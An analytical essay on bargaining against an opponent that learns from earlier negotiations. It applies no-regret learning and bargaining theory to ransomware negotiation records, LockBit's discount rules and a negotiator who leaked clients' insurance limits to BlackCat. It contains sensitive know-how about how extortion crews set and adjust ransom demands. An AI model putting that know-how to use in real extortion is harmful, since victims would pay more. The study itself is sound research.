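# Bargaining against an opponent that learns from its earlier negotiations

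## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Bargaining is how two parties who could both gain from a deal settle its terms. Although textbooks mostly describe two people of similar experience, in many real negotiations one side bargains with a series of counterparties and changes its approach after each, while the other negotiates once and sees none of that history. Insurance adjusters have worked this way for generations. Online sellers now do it with pricing algorithms, companies are starting to do it with AI agents, and criminals do it with ransomware, software that encrypts an organisation's files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key.

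Hack and Wu (2021), in *"We wait, because we know you." Inside the ransomware negotiation economics*, printed a chat between a firm and a ransomware crew that wanted about $13 million. When the firm asked where the figure came from, the crew answered that it used "mathematical algorithms for each client" and that the price depended on the client's finances and line of business. The firm offered $300,000, and the crew refused, citing lawsuits, investors and customers' trust. When the firm raised its offer to $350,000, the crew told it to multiply that by ten. At $425,000 the crew repeated the demand and added that the price would double in 21 hours. The firm then wrote that $500,000 was its final offer and that it was prepared for what would follow, and the crew accepted.

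The price alone does not show who did well, even though the beginner got a 96% discount. $500,000 may have been the least the crew would take. Or the crew may have known from earlier cases roughly the most that firms of this kind will pay, and opened at $13 million with that in mind. Hack and Wu, who work at the security company Fox-IT, lean towards the second reading. They write that the victim is new to the game, while the adversary "has played many games to decide an optimal strategy". Their records of this one crew cover 105 victims.

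### Prices, ranges and policies

A party's *reservation price* is the worst price at which it would still rather make the deal than walk away, meaning the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School calls this the "reservation point" and advises negotiators to estimate the other side's before deciding whether to make the first offer. If the buyer's reservation price is above the seller's, the prices between them form the *bargaining range*. CropWatch's *Gold Star Negotiations*, a guide for farmers, draws this range as the overlap of two bars on a price line. Both sides prefer any price in the range to no deal, so they bargain over which of those prices to agree on.

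For example, a firm that would lose $900,000 by rebuilding its systems without the key will pay up to that much. The crew will walk away from anything under $200,000, because a small settlement still takes time and encourages later victims to hold out. The range is therefore $200,000 to $900,000. The crew opens at $1.6 million and halves its demand to $800,000 when the firm counters with $400,000. It then comes down $50,000 each time the firm goes up $50,000, and they meet at $600,000.

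The crew has followed a *concession policy*, a rule for setting an opening demand and deciding when and how much to concede. This policy is soft. Under a harder one, the crew would answer the first counteroffer by cutting its demand by only a quarter, to $1.2 million, and then match the firm's concessions as before. The same firm, again starting from $400,000, would settle at $800,000, which is $200,000 more than it pays under the soft policy.

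The hard policy loses deals with firms whose limit is $700,000, which would settle at $600,000 under the soft policy. The crew values a walk-away no more than a deal at its reservation price of $200,000, so it gives up $400,000 on each of these firms, against the $200,000 it gains on each firm with the higher limit. The hard policy therefore pays only if more than two-thirds of firms can go to $900,000. A crew can estimate that fraction reasonably well from a hundred old cases, but not from a single negotiation.

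That crew is a *learner*, the side that changes its concession policy between encounters based on what earlier counterparties did. Its old cases are *pooled data*, records of many counterparties that the learner uses together. The firm is a *one-time counterparty* because it meets the learner once and gains nothing from what the learner does later. A *repeat player* negotiates many times, for itself or for others, and so cares how its behaviour now affects later offers. An insurer that handles ransom claims for hundreds of clients is a repeat player, whether or not it learns anything from them.

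The contrast between one-time parties and repeat players comes from law. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, contrasts the "one-shotter", such as a person injured in a car accident, with a repeat player, such as the insurance company on the other side. The company has what Galanter calls "advance intelligence". It writes the form contract, and it can risk losing one case because it is concerned with its total result over many. Galanter treats the difference as a matter of degree and allows the one-shotter one advantage. A party that expects no further dealings can "do his damnedest without fear of reprisal", provided it convinces the other side that it really might. The firm seems to use this advantage in its last message to its extortionists, where it says it is prepared for the consequences.

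### How a policy changes

People can update a policy by sharing what happened in earlier negotiations. LockBit, a ransomware group, rents its software to partners called affiliates, who break into networks and negotiate the ransoms themselves. *Negotiating with LockBit* (Sentsova, 2023) describes how the group's leaders polled affiliates in September 2023. The leaders complained that newcomers accepted very small ransoms, and that recovery companies, which negotiate for victims, kept statistics on those payments and then asked experienced affiliates for the same terms. Insurance Journal (2023) reported the same worry, that low and inconsistent ransoms had "set an unfavorable tone for future negotiations".

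LockBit banned discounts of more than half the opening demand from 1 October. It also recommended ransoms by size of victim, from 3–10% of revenue for companies earning up to $100 million down to 0.1–3% for those above $1 billion, figures it said came from "the study of many successful and profitable deals". In Sentsova's account, the group arrived at these rules through old chats, arguments and a vote, and someone had to organise the process. Gray, Manatova and colleagues, in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, studied a later leak of LockBit's internal database, which listed 208 distinct victims over 132 days and 35 affiliates who negotiated, or about six victims each. A group can therefore have hundreds of past negotiations and still have a near-beginner negotiating, unless someone pools what the affiliates know.

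A statistical rule can do the same job. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of eBay, which observes numerous auctions a day for similar items, while most buyers take part in a few at best. From past bids, the seller can estimate how buyers' limits are spread and then compute the lowest price at which it should agree to sell. Engineers at Yahoo did this for search advertising, keyword by keyword. A company with an AI agent can also feed transcripts and final prices back into training, so that the model becomes more likely to do whatever came before a good price. Nobody has to write down the new policy, and it may be impossible to do so.

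The argument that follows applies to any of these learning methods. It requires only a choice of policies, a record of what each earned, and some way of moving towards those that earned more. The method affects speed and cost, but every learner depends on future counterparties resembling past ones, an assumption that Nedelec and colleagues call crucial for their auctions. If firms start keeping better backups, the notebook, the regression and the retrained model all go out of date.

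### Knowing the population and knowing the counterparty

In the ransom example, *population knowledge* is knowing what share of firms can pay $900,000, and *individual knowledge* is knowing whether the firm now in the chat can. Pooled data supplies population knowledge.

Suppose half of all firms have the $900,000 limit and half the $700,000 limit. The crew's best single policy is the soft one, which collects $600,000 from every firm. If the crew also knew each firm's limit, it would play hard against the first group and soft against the second, for an average of $700,000. More records of other firms would not earn the crew the extra $100,000, because it already knows the shares exactly.

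Economists who study customer data make a similar distinction. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, separate "across-user learning", where a firm pools different customers' data, from "within-user learning", where it learns from the same customer's repeated use. A learner that meets a counterparty only once has to learn about that counterparty during the encounter or just before it. According to *Inside LockBit* (2025), LockBit's affiliates read the files they have stolen to judge what the victim can pay. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025), in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, treat negotiation as another way for the attacker to revise its estimate of the victim's willingness to pay, with the victim's patience as a sign that the limit is low.

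How much is a known limit worth? Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, apply the standard model in which two sides take turns to make offers. If the crew knows the victim's limit v, and c is the crew's own cost, the predicted ransom is

p = c + (v − c) × (1 − f) / (1 − fg)

where f and g are the fractions of a deal's value that survive one round of delay for the firm and for the crew. The more a delay hurts the firm, the lower f is and the higher the ransom. Put c at $200,000, and let each round cost the firm 6% and the crew 2%. A firm with a $900,000 limit then pays about $733,000, and one with a $700,000 limit about $581,000. The crew's patience is the same in both cases. The gap comes entirely from v, which is a fact about one firm.

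Pooled data can still help a crew read an individual victim. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) starts from the premise that one person's data is informative about others with similar traits. A crew that sorts old cases by revenue can replace the overall average with one for firms of the victim's size, as LockBit's recommended percentages do. Old cases also help in interpreting what a victim says. Nearly every victim pleads a bad year, and a crew that has read two hundred such pleas knows how far to discount the next one. Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of this: when people's signals share a common error but their tastes differ, many observations isolate the error, and an observer can then subtract it from each person's signal. This correction requires a signal from that person, so a crew with no information about the firm in the chat has only the average.

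### Learning without regret

Theorists judge a learner by its *regret*. Regret is what the learner would have earned by using the best single policy every time against the same counterparties, minus what it did earn. The best policy is identified in hindsight. *No-regret learning for repeated non-cooperative games with lossy bandits* (2022) gives the usual formal condition, which is that a learning rule is no-regret if total regret divided by the number of rounds goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. A *no-regret algorithm* therefore ends up doing about as well on average as the best fixed policy in hindsight.

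Suppose the crew meets five firms and picks the soft or the hard policy for each. Its earnings are the amount it gets above its $200,000 reservation price. The soft policy earns $400,000 from any firm. The hard policy earns $600,000 from a firm with the $900,000 limit and nothing from one with the $700,000 limit. The crew uses multiplicative weights, which *Game Manipulators* (2023) describes as the most-studied no-regret algorithm. Both policies start with equal weight, and the crew picks each with a probability proportional to its weight. After each firm, the crew raises each policy's weight by 5% for every $100,000 the policy earned or would have earned from that firm.

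| Firm | Firm's limit | Chance crew plays hard | Soft would earn | Hard would earn | Crew earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900,000 | 50% | $400,000 | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $900,000 | 52% | $400,000 | $600,000 | $504,000 |
| 3 | $700,000 | 54% | $400,000 | $0 | $184,000 |
| 4 | $700,000 | 49% | $400,000 | $0 | $202,000 |
| 5 | $900,000 | 45% | $400,000 | $600,000 | $490,000 |
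| Total | | | $2,000,000 | $1,800,000 | $1,880,000 |

The first two firms push the crew towards the hard policy, which hurts it with the third. The better fixed choice would have been the soft policy, at $2 million. The crew's regret is $120,000, or $24,000 per firm. With the usual tuning of the step size, total regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of firms, so regret per firm falls as the crew faces more of them.

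The benchmark in this example is modest. A crew that knew every limit in advance would have made $2.6 million from these five firms. A no-regret guarantee does not help close the gap between the benchmark and that total, because it only compares the crew with the best single policy used against every firm.

The example also makes learning easier for the crew than it would be in practice, because the crew always finds out what the other policy would have earned. A real crew that settles at $600,000 never learns whether the firm would have paid $800,000. Algorithms for that situation, such as EXP3, have to try policies at random and estimate what the others would have earned, and they learn more slowly.

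Finally, the hindsight comparison treats the counterparties' behaviour as fixed. That is reasonable for firms that negotiate once and know nothing of the crew's past, but much less so for an opponent that comes back. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (2024) points out that many common no-regret algorithms, including EXP3 and multiplicative weights, are "mean-based", meaning that with high probability they play whatever has done about best so far. An opponent who knows this can plan its own moves accordingly, so *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) has the learner balance low regret against keeping that opponent from working out the learner's payoffs.

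### The two questions

The arithmetic above suggests that the learner's advantage may not keep growing. After 100 firms, the crew knows the share with the high limit to within about five percentage points, and after 10,000, to within half a point. The other 9,900 cases change its policy only if the true share is close to two-thirds. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in the policy article *Data-enabled learning*, similarly observe that businesses that learn from customers often stop benefiting from more data after a fairly small number of customers. They were writing about improving products, though, and a bargainer may have more to gain. It needs separate cases for each finer grouping of firms, by industry, insurance cover or state of backups, and fresh cases when the population keeps changing.

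A party that negotiates only once has little incentive to guard what its opponent learns. Bergemann and colleagues note that people who give up their data weigh only their own gains and losses. A ransomware victim is in the same position, because what its chat reveals about similar firms harms later victims. A repeat player has more reason to be careful and more ways to act. A returning buyer may hide how much it could pay because revealing it would worsen its later terms (the *ratchet effect*). This causes the seller *strategic regret*, the revenue it loses compared with posting the best fixed price to a buyer who never lies. An *optimizer*, a player who knows that its opponent runs a learning algorithm and plans its moves to shape what that algorithm learns, can aim for the *Stackelberg value*, the best payoff available from committing to a strategy first and letting the other side respond.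 A firm facing its first ransom note can do neither alone, but it can hire a recovery company. By LockBit's own account, those companies' statistics hurt the group enough to make it rewrite its rules.

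## What records of ransomware negotiations show

LockBit's leaders believed that past deals were lowering their prices. Records of what gangs demanded and what victims paid are better evidence than a gang's opinion of its own pricing, and two studies have collected hundreds of these records. Hack and Wu had access to chats and payments through their work at Fox-IT. Meurs and colleagues, one of whom works for the Dutch police, combined police files with published chats.

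### Prices that follow revenue

Hack and Wu have records of two ransomware groups. They collected 681 negotiations by one group in 2019. The victim paid in 116 of these (17%), and the average payment was $400,767. The other group, the crew that settled for $500,000, went after only large and profitable companies. Hack and Wu followed it from late 2020 into early 2021. Fifteen of its 105 victims paid, and the average payment was $2,392,661, although the paper elsewhere gives the size of this set as 30 negotiations.

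They write a group's profit over all its victims as

P = Σ (r × l × m × f − c)

where r is the ransom agreed with a victim, l the share left after converting the cryptocurrency, m the share left after the software supplier's commission, and c the cost of the attack. The term f is 1 if the victim pays and 0 if not. Suppose a crew demands $100,000 from each of two victims, loses 10% in conversion, pays a 20% commission and spends $50 on each attack. If one victim pays, the crew makes $71,900. The price affects this sum twice, because raising r also turns some payers into non-payers. One price for everybody is therefore too high for small victims and too low for large ones. CryptoLocker, a program from 2013, nevertheless charged everybody about $400.

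*Price discrimination* means charging buyers different prices for the same thing. In first-degree price discrimination, the seller charges each buyer according to what that buyer is willing to pay. In the second degree, every buyer sees the same price list, usually with discounts for quantity. In the third degree, the price depends on a visible trait such as age or company size. Hack and Wu found a quantity discount in the price list of a Chinese group, which asked $3,000 per computer for up to nine machines, $1,500 for 10 to 49, and as little as $260 for 5,000 or more. Read literally, the list meant that unlocking nine computers cost $27,000 and unlocking ten cost $15,000.

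Researchers argue that the two main ransomware groups they studied set prices by company size. They knew the annual revenue of 32 of the 116 victims who paid in the 2019 records. The ten companies with revenue of $100 million or more paid a median of about $2,200 per million dollars of revenue, or 0.22%. The 22 smaller companies paid less money but a larger share of their revenue, with a median of about $10,550 per million, or 1.06%.

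Some of the percentages in the paper are wrong, including the 0.22% it attributes to the small firms. A Fortune 500 company with revenue of $17.5 billion paid $14.4 million, or $822 per million of revenue, which the paper converts to 0.00822% instead of 0.0822%. The ratios themselves are correct. A line fitted to the 32 payments on logarithmic scales gives a payment of around $100,000 for a company with $10 million in revenue, around $315,000 for one with $100 million, and around $1 million for one with $1 billion.

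### Did the crew know what each victim would pay?

Hack and Wu draw a much stronger conclusion, that attackers know before the negotiation starts how much a victim will end up paying. The 32 payments are poor evidence that attackers can predict this for individual victims. The correlation between revenue and ransom is 0.62 on logarithmic scales, so revenue accounts for about 39% of the variation. Payments were typically above or below the fitted line by a factor of nearly three. Three firms with revenue of $7 million paid $66,917, $87,422 and $368,576. In the 2020–21 records, two companies with revenue of $1 billion paid $500,000 and $1.5 million.

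A tighter correlation between revenue and final price would not prove foreknowledge either. Victims make offers too, and larger companies can offer more, so final prices would follow revenue even if the crew knew nothing. To test foreknowledge, a researcher would need to compare each final price with the crew's private forecast, written down before the chat began. Hack and Wu explain that they studied only final prices because outsiders rarely see how a gang sets its demands.

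Hack and Wu's own cases suggest that crews guessed a good deal about how much victims would pay. Two victims faced the same demand of $1 million, but one paid $350,000 and the other $150,000. The crew negotiating with the Fortune 500 company justified its demand of $28.75 million by multiplying the number of locked servers by the hours and wages needed to restore them. Hack and Wu suspect that the crew had not studied the company's accounts closely. The 565 victims from 2019 who paid nothing may also be a sign of guesswork, because a crew that knew each firm's limit would have asked for slightly less and lost only the firms whose limit was too low to bother with. Perhaps most of the 565 were firms of that kind, but this cannot be confirmed from the records.

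Ryan, Fokker and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation*, build the crew's uncertainty into a model. Its estimate of what the data is worth to the victim scatters around the true value with a spread of

σ = k / (k + I)

where I is what the crew spends on research and k is the spending that brings the spread down to one half. At that level, about two-thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.65 of the truth. To get two-thirds of them within about 10%, the crew must spend nine times as much. The formula is an assumption, since nobody has measured the spread, but it captures a sensible point about cost: each further improvement is dearer than the last, so a crew stops before its estimate is exact. Ryan and colleagues think perfect accuracy highly unlikely.

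The payments in the Fox-IT records are consistent with a crew that knows roughly what firms of a given size pay and bargains to find out how much a particular victim will pay.

### High demands, large discounts and more payments

Meurs and colleagues started with 525 attacks reported to the police between January 2019 and January 2023, and 116 handled by an incident response firm, a company that helps victims investigate, recover and sometimes negotiate. They dropped failed attacks, attacks on private individuals and duplicates, which left 481 organisations, of which 119 (25%) paid. They also collected 237 negotiation chats involving 23 ransomware groups from the website ransomware.live. The police and response-firm files describe the victim, including its revenue, backups and insurance, while the chats show how the bargaining went.

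They split each case into six stages: whether the attacker is willing to negotiate, whether the victim engages, whether the attacker offers a discount, how large it is, whether the victim pays, and what happens afterwards. Some cases drop out along the way. For the first five stages, they ran regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with one factor while holding the others fixed.

In the files, victims seldom paid a low, fixed demand, especially one below €10,000. They paid much more often when the crew opened with a high demand and then offered a large discount. The breakdown by size of discount covers 87 cases, and 62 of those victims (71%) paid. Of the other 394 organisations, 57 (14%) paid. A crew that saw these figures might open high with every victim and then come down.

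Selection explains this pattern. Attackers send low fixed demands to victims they catch with cheap, automated attacks, and negotiate only with victims worth the effort. Among those, the ones who badly need their files are the most likely to make contact, and the ones who keep talking are the most likely to be offered a lower price. By the time attackers offer a discount, the remaining victims are the ones most inclined to pay.

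Suppose a crew demands €5,000 from each of 100 shops that can manage without their files, and 10 pay. It then demands €1 million from each of 100 manufacturers without backups. Forty get in touch, the crew lowers its demand to €400,000, and 30 pay. The payment rate is three times as high at 80 times the price, but only because the manufacturers needed their files more. The crew can't tell from these results how many manufacturers would have paid if it had asked for €400,000 at the start.

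The regressions support this reading. With backups, revenue and the course of the negotiation held fixed, a higher opening demand in the police data goes with slightly less payment, though the estimate is just short of statistical significance. The same negative relationship is strong in the chats. Larger discounts don't bring in more payers either. Of the 16 victims whose discount was 25% or less, 14 paid, compared with 10 of the 17 whose discount was above 75%.

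Meurs and colleagues also suggest that a high first figure makes the later price feel like a bargain. In their regression, victims who were offered a discount of any size were more likely to pay. This psychological effect could explain that result, but so could attackers offering discounts to victims who already sound ready to pay.

### Why a victim should not just send more messages

The number of messages in a chat is even more strongly related to the outcome. The discounts in this table are averages over the chats in which the attacker lowered the price.

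| Messages in the chat | Chats | Attacker lowered the price | Average discount | Victim paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 43 | 0% | none | 0% |
| 11–25 | 44 | 23% | 23% | 5% |
| 26–50 | 65 | 46% | 42% | 20% |
| 51–100 | 63 | 73% | 50% | 44% |
| More than 100 | 22 | 86% | 65% | 46% |

Long chats would go with payments even if no message ever changed anybody's mind, so that pattern alone is not a reason to tell victims to keep writing. A deal produces messages, because the two sides have to arrange the payment, test the decryption tool and sort out problems. In the chat that ended at $500,000, Hack and Wu print 48 messages, 15 of which came after the crew had accepted the offer. A victim that restores its systems from backups stops writing, so its chat is short and ends without payment. The crew also chooses how long to talk, and will spend more time on a victim it expects to pay.

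The police data measure length in days. By contrast, Meurs and colleagues found in these data that longer negotiations led to payment less often, though they led to discounts more often. A three-week negotiation may contain very few messages because the victim is stalling or its directors cannot agree. To learn whether persistence earns a discount, someone would have to randomly assign some victims to persist and others not to, then compare the results. A response firm with many clients could perhaps do this, but a single victim could not.

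The records suggest that the first price and the first deadline are negotiable. None of the 43 shortest chats brought a lower price, so a victim that leaves after the first exchange should not expect one. Hack and Wu found that the group from 2020–21 extended its countdown in almost all cases while talks were still going on. One victim was two days past the deadline on a $12 million demand when the crew told it to guarantee $1 million within 24 hours or face a demand of $24 million. The victim kept pleading for time and eventually paid $1.5 million. Meurs and colleagues note that experienced negotiators know crews seldom carry out the threat to double the price, but a victim negotiating for the first time would not know this from its own experience.

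### Backups, response firms and insurance

Working backups have the clearest effect in the police data. Victims that could restore everything were less likely to negotiate and less likely to pay. The regression estimate implies that a firm with an otherwise even chance of paying would have less than a 1% chance if its backups worked. The sample is small and the estimate imprecise, so a chance as high as 18% would also fit the data. The result is believable because a firm that can rebuild cheaply has a low reservation price. Backups that worked only partly, or that the attackers had ruined, made no detectable difference to payment.

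In the files Meurs and colleagues studied, backups helped victims by letting them leave the negotiation. Victims with full backups were less likely to be offered a discount, probably because so few of them stayed to ask. Bargaining theory had led the researchers to expect that well-prepared victims would also win discounts more often, since they can wait.

Victims that brought in a response firm were far more likely to negotiate and more likely to get a discount. Their discounts were no larger, though, and they were no more or less likely to pay. The firms may lead victims to negotiate, or victims that have already decided to negotiate may hire them. Meurs and colleagues doubt the skill of professional negotiators because average payments rose from about $6,000 in 2018 to $1.13 million in 2025. That comparison is unfair to the negotiators, since the crews moved from small victims to large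 ones over the same years.

Insurance had no detectable effect on whether victims negotiated or paid. Meurs and colleagues suggest this may be because policies often cover lost business as well as the ransom, which makes both paying and holding out cheaper. With so few cases, they could also have missed a moderate effect. Insured victims did receive discounts about a fifth smaller for the same opening demand and similar circumstances, as would be expected if crews had found their policies.

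### Differences between groups and changes over time

The chats allow a comparison of concession policies. Four groups account for two-thirds of them.

| Group | Chats | Median opening demand | Average discount | Victims who paid | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit 3.0 | 45 | $1.4 million | 7.7% | 6.7% | $40,000 |
| Akira | 61 | $390,000 | 22.4% | 32.8% | $256,000 |
| Conti | 32 | $1.04 million | 40.9% | 31.2% | $224,000 |
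| REvil | 20 | $2.75 million | 34.9% | 35.0% | $348,000 |

The averages appear to count a chat without a discount as zero. LockBit's average is low partly because it lowered its price in fewer than a third of its chats. Meurs and colleagues think its inflexibility was a poor strategy, and the table seems to support this view. Multiplying the share of victims who paid by the average payment gives about $2,700 per chat for LockBit and about $84,000 for Akira.

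A stiff policy is not necessarily a mistake, though. In the model by Ryan and colleagues, the chance that a crew breaks off after receiving a counteroffer C to a demand R is

1 − (C/R)^a

where a measures the crew's aggression. When the victim offers half, a lenient crew with a = 0.5 leaves 29% of the time and an aggressive one with a = 2 leaves 75% of the time. Aggression loses deals but teaches later victims and their negotiators not to open low. Whether it pays depends on how many deals it loses, which is exactly what the chats measure badly. LockBit's 6.7% represents three paying victims. Gray and colleagues cite figures from the British police, who seized the group's servers in 2024, according to which 54.1% of LockBit 3.0's victims paid at its peak.

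An eightfold gap for the same group must come largely from differences in which cases reach each set of records. In *Preliminary Insights in the Language of Extortion in Ransomware Dialogues*, Cerutti, Giacomin and colleagues used a public collection covering the same 23 groups and one more. They describe its sources as the gangs' leak sites and disclosures from incident response. Groups threaten to publish material on victims who refuse to pay, so refusals may well be overrepresented. If some groups publish more chats than others, the comparison between LockBit and Akira is also unreliable.

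Payment rates can differ even when they are calculated from the same complete leak. Compass Security's *LockBit breach insights from a ransomware groups internal data* (2025) counted 16 payments in LockBit's leaked database, which is 8% of the 208 chats and 17% of the 97 victims who wrote back. Gray and colleagues confirmed 18 payments in the same database, which they put at 11.5% of 156 targeted companies. Those 18 payments are 22% of the 81 victims who negotiated. They traced about $2.5 million in ransoms, including a single payment of roughly $2 million.

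Neither study can show that a group changed its concession policy because of what earlier victims did. Hack and Wu write that attackers improve their profits by trial and error, but they compare two groups in different years, and the later group's average payment was six times as high mainly because it picked bigger companies. Meurs and colleagues also compare groups rather than following one through time. A proper test would put a single group's negotiations in date order and check whether its demands and discounts changed after a run of refusals or quick payments. Ransomware groups in general began shifting from fixed prices to haggling around 2016, but that could have happened because groups learned or because new groups replaced old ones.

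The LockBit rules of October 2023 remain the best direct evidence that a group changed its policy in response to past deals. Sentsova quotes the complaint that led to them, in which the leaders wrote that a victim with revenue of $2 billion had paid only $100,000. Soon after the rules changed, CDW, an American IT company with revenue of about $20 billion, offered $1.1 million against a demand of $80 million. Sentsova gives the demand as 0.0004% of revenue, but it was 0.4%, inside the range LockBit recommended for companies of that size. Because the rules capped discounts at half, the least an affiliate could accept was $40 million, 36 times the offer. LockBit refused and announced that it would publish CDW's data. No available figures compare LockBit's income before and after the new rules, and the police broke up its operation less than five months after the rules changed.

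### What victims got for their money

How a crew treats one victim can also change its reputation for keeping its word with the next. Meurs and colleagues found that, of the 119 victims in the police data who paid, three never received a key and eight received one that came late or only partly worked. At least nine faced a further demand after paying. In one case, the attacker accepted €10,000 and then asked for about €1.3 million, claiming that the price had been per server. The victim refused and spent €2.5 million to €3.5 million on recovery. Another victim received one of three keys, argued that withholding the others would ruin the attacker's reputation, and got them without paying more.

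Seventeen of the 481 organisations were attacked a second time. In the two cases where the second attack came almost immediately, the victim had not paid and had restored its backups without first cleaning its systems. No victim that paid after its first attack was attacked again within a year. Meurs and colleagues conclude that crews mostly honour their agreements because cheating would lose them future ransoms. Compass Security reports that LockBit also honoured its agreements in 2025, when every victim that paid received the decryption tool, although the group's managers had to step in twice.

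Reputation works for decryption because a victim can see whether its files open, but a victim cannot see whether a criminal has deleted a copy of its data. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) says advisers used to recommend paying LockBit on the theory that the group had a financial interest in keeping its promises. When the police took over LockBit's servers in February 2024, they found that the group had kept the data of victims who paid. Coveware, a response firm that negotiates for victims, also describes a case from June 2026, in which attackers stole customer records from the software company Klue and somebody reportedly paid for their deletion. A separate criminal group turned out to hold samples of the data and the victims' names.

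In autumn 2026, somebody leaked the internal chats of the Silent Ransom Group, which steals files from law firms and threatens to publish them. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the leak exposed the identities of several victims that had paid to keep their incident secret. The police data end in January 2023 and contain no cases of attackers demanding payment again over data they hadn't deleted. The low failure rates in those data therefore apply to payments for a decryption key and are little evidence of whether paying for secrecy works.

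### Payment rates and ransom sizes in 2026

All the recent figures come from firms that sell security or recovery services, and each firm counts different victims. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025* gives Coveware's figures from its own cases for the third quarter of 2025. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) compares GuidePoint Security's negotiations with those of a year earlier.

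| Collected by | Quarter | Victims who paid | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Q3 2025 | 23% | about $377,000 | $140,000 |
| Coveware | Q2 2026 | record low; 15% where attackers only stole data | $1,880,612 | $150,000 |
| Coveware | Q3 2026 | slightly more than in Q2 | $1,025,278 | $400,000 |
| GuidePoint | Q3 2025 | 50% of 18 | $240,000 | not given |
| GuidePoint | Q3 2026 | just under 21% of 29 | $321,000 | not given |

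Payment rates are much higher in surveys. For *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), Sophos surveyed 2,158 organisations that had suffered an attack. Of those whose data the attackers had encrypted, 48% said they paid. That figure leaves out attacks that failed to encrypt anything, where victims have less reason to pay. The median demand was $698,000, down from $1.3 million in the previous year's report.

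The averages in the table vary widely because a few payments dominate them. Coveware attributes the high second-quarter figure largely to the Silent Ransom Group's campaign against law firms. In the third quarter, the average fell by 45% while the median rose by 167%. GuidePoint's 34% increase is based on about six payers, and Hinton reports that its cases tend to be more severe.

In GuidePoint's cases, fewer victims paid, and those who did paid more. This can happen without crews getting better at bargaining, because the average payment rises when victims with low limits stop paying. The crews' average takings per negotiation are a better measure of their bargaining. On GuidePoint's figures, these fell from $120,000 to about $66,000 in a year. On Coveware's, they probably rose, since the average payment almost tripled while the payment rate stayed near its low.

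A wider count suggests a decline, at least through 2025. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found about $820 million in ransom payments in 2025, 8% less than in 2024, although the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by about half (cited in Trent, 2026, *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*). Takings per claimed attack therefore fell by nearly 40%. Gangs sometimes exaggerate their claims, so the true fall may be smaller.

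Ransomware crews have responded to this resistance differently. Akira attacks large numbers of medium-sized companies and asks for less, and Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) credits it with an above-average payment rate. CL0P has kept to one method, stealing data from many companies at once through a flaw in software they share. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in CL0P's first such campaign, in 2021, when companies had little idea what had been taken and many thought paying would end the problem. By its fifth campaign, in late 2025, CL0P was making the same threat to companies that had learned that a promise not to publish stolen data was worth little.

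## How extortionists learn one victim's limit

The Fox-IT records suggest that a crew starts with a rough estimate of what a firm can pay, based mostly on its revenue, and has to bargain to learn more. In five cases in 2023, operators of the BlackCat ransomware found out more easily because the victim's negotiator told them.

### A negotiator who sold his clients' limits

Angelo Martino negotiated for DigitalMint, an incident response firm. When he pleaded guilty in April 2026, he and the prosecutors signed a statement of what he had done, the *Factual Proffer* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2026). His employer gave him the details of each attack and demand, and usually the client's insurance coverage and negotiating strategy. He bargained with the attackers in a live chat on BlackCat's website, and DigitalMint typically saved copies of the chat for itself and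 the client.

From April 2023, Martino also wrote to the crew in a second chat that neither DigitalMint nor its clients could see. He used it to pass on the clients' insurance limits and bargaining positions while the ransoms were still being negotiated, and the crew paid him a share of the ransoms.

One of the five clients was a hospitality company that a BlackCat affiliate attacked in September 2023. In the hidden chat, Martino told the crew that the insurer was approving only small amounts. He advised the crew to keep refusing offers until he found out the maximum, to search the stolen files for the insurance policy, and to mention the insurer by name. In the visible chat, he pleaded that $17 million would put the company out of business and offered $1 million. The crew replied that it knew "how much you can pay" and told the company to contact its insurer. Martino later added privately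 that the client needed the decryption tool, so the crew might threaten to delete it. He also said the client wanted to raise its offer but the insurer was resisting. The company paid about $16.5 million.

These messages were more useful to the crew than a single figure for the company's limit, because that limit was still changing as the insurer released money in steps. The crew learned from Martino's reports that it could safely refuse the offer at each step, and which threat would hurt most. Because the crew had the company's files, nobody would have found its knowledge of the insurance strange.

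| Client | Month of attack (2023) | Ransom paid |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | April | $26,793,000 |
| Hospitality company | September | $16,484,000 |
| Financial services company | October | $25,660,000 |
| Retailer | October | $6,100,000 |
| Medical company | October | $213,000 |
| Total | | $75,250,000 |

It is hard to say how much of the $75 million an honest negotiator would have saved the clients, because the signed statement does not include the crew's opening demands. Martino's plea suggests that the crew demanded about $17 million from the hospitality company, which would mean the company got a discount of only 3%. The four gangs that Meurs and colleagues compared gave average discounts between 7.7% and 40.9%. Discounts of that size would have brought the price down to between $15.7 million and $10 million, so the leak may have cost this client between $0.8 million and $6.4 million.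 The estimate is crude because BlackCat was not one of the four gangs.

Martino also attacked companies himself, with two other security professionals, Kevin Martin and Ryan Goldberg. They demanded $1.38 million from a medical device company, which paid about $1.27 million. Their other four victims paid nothing, including a doctor's office asked for $5 million. These results can't be compared directly with those of the five clients, because the prosecutors' list of clients includes only those who paid. Still, demanding $5 million from a doctor's office suggests that the three men were guessing.

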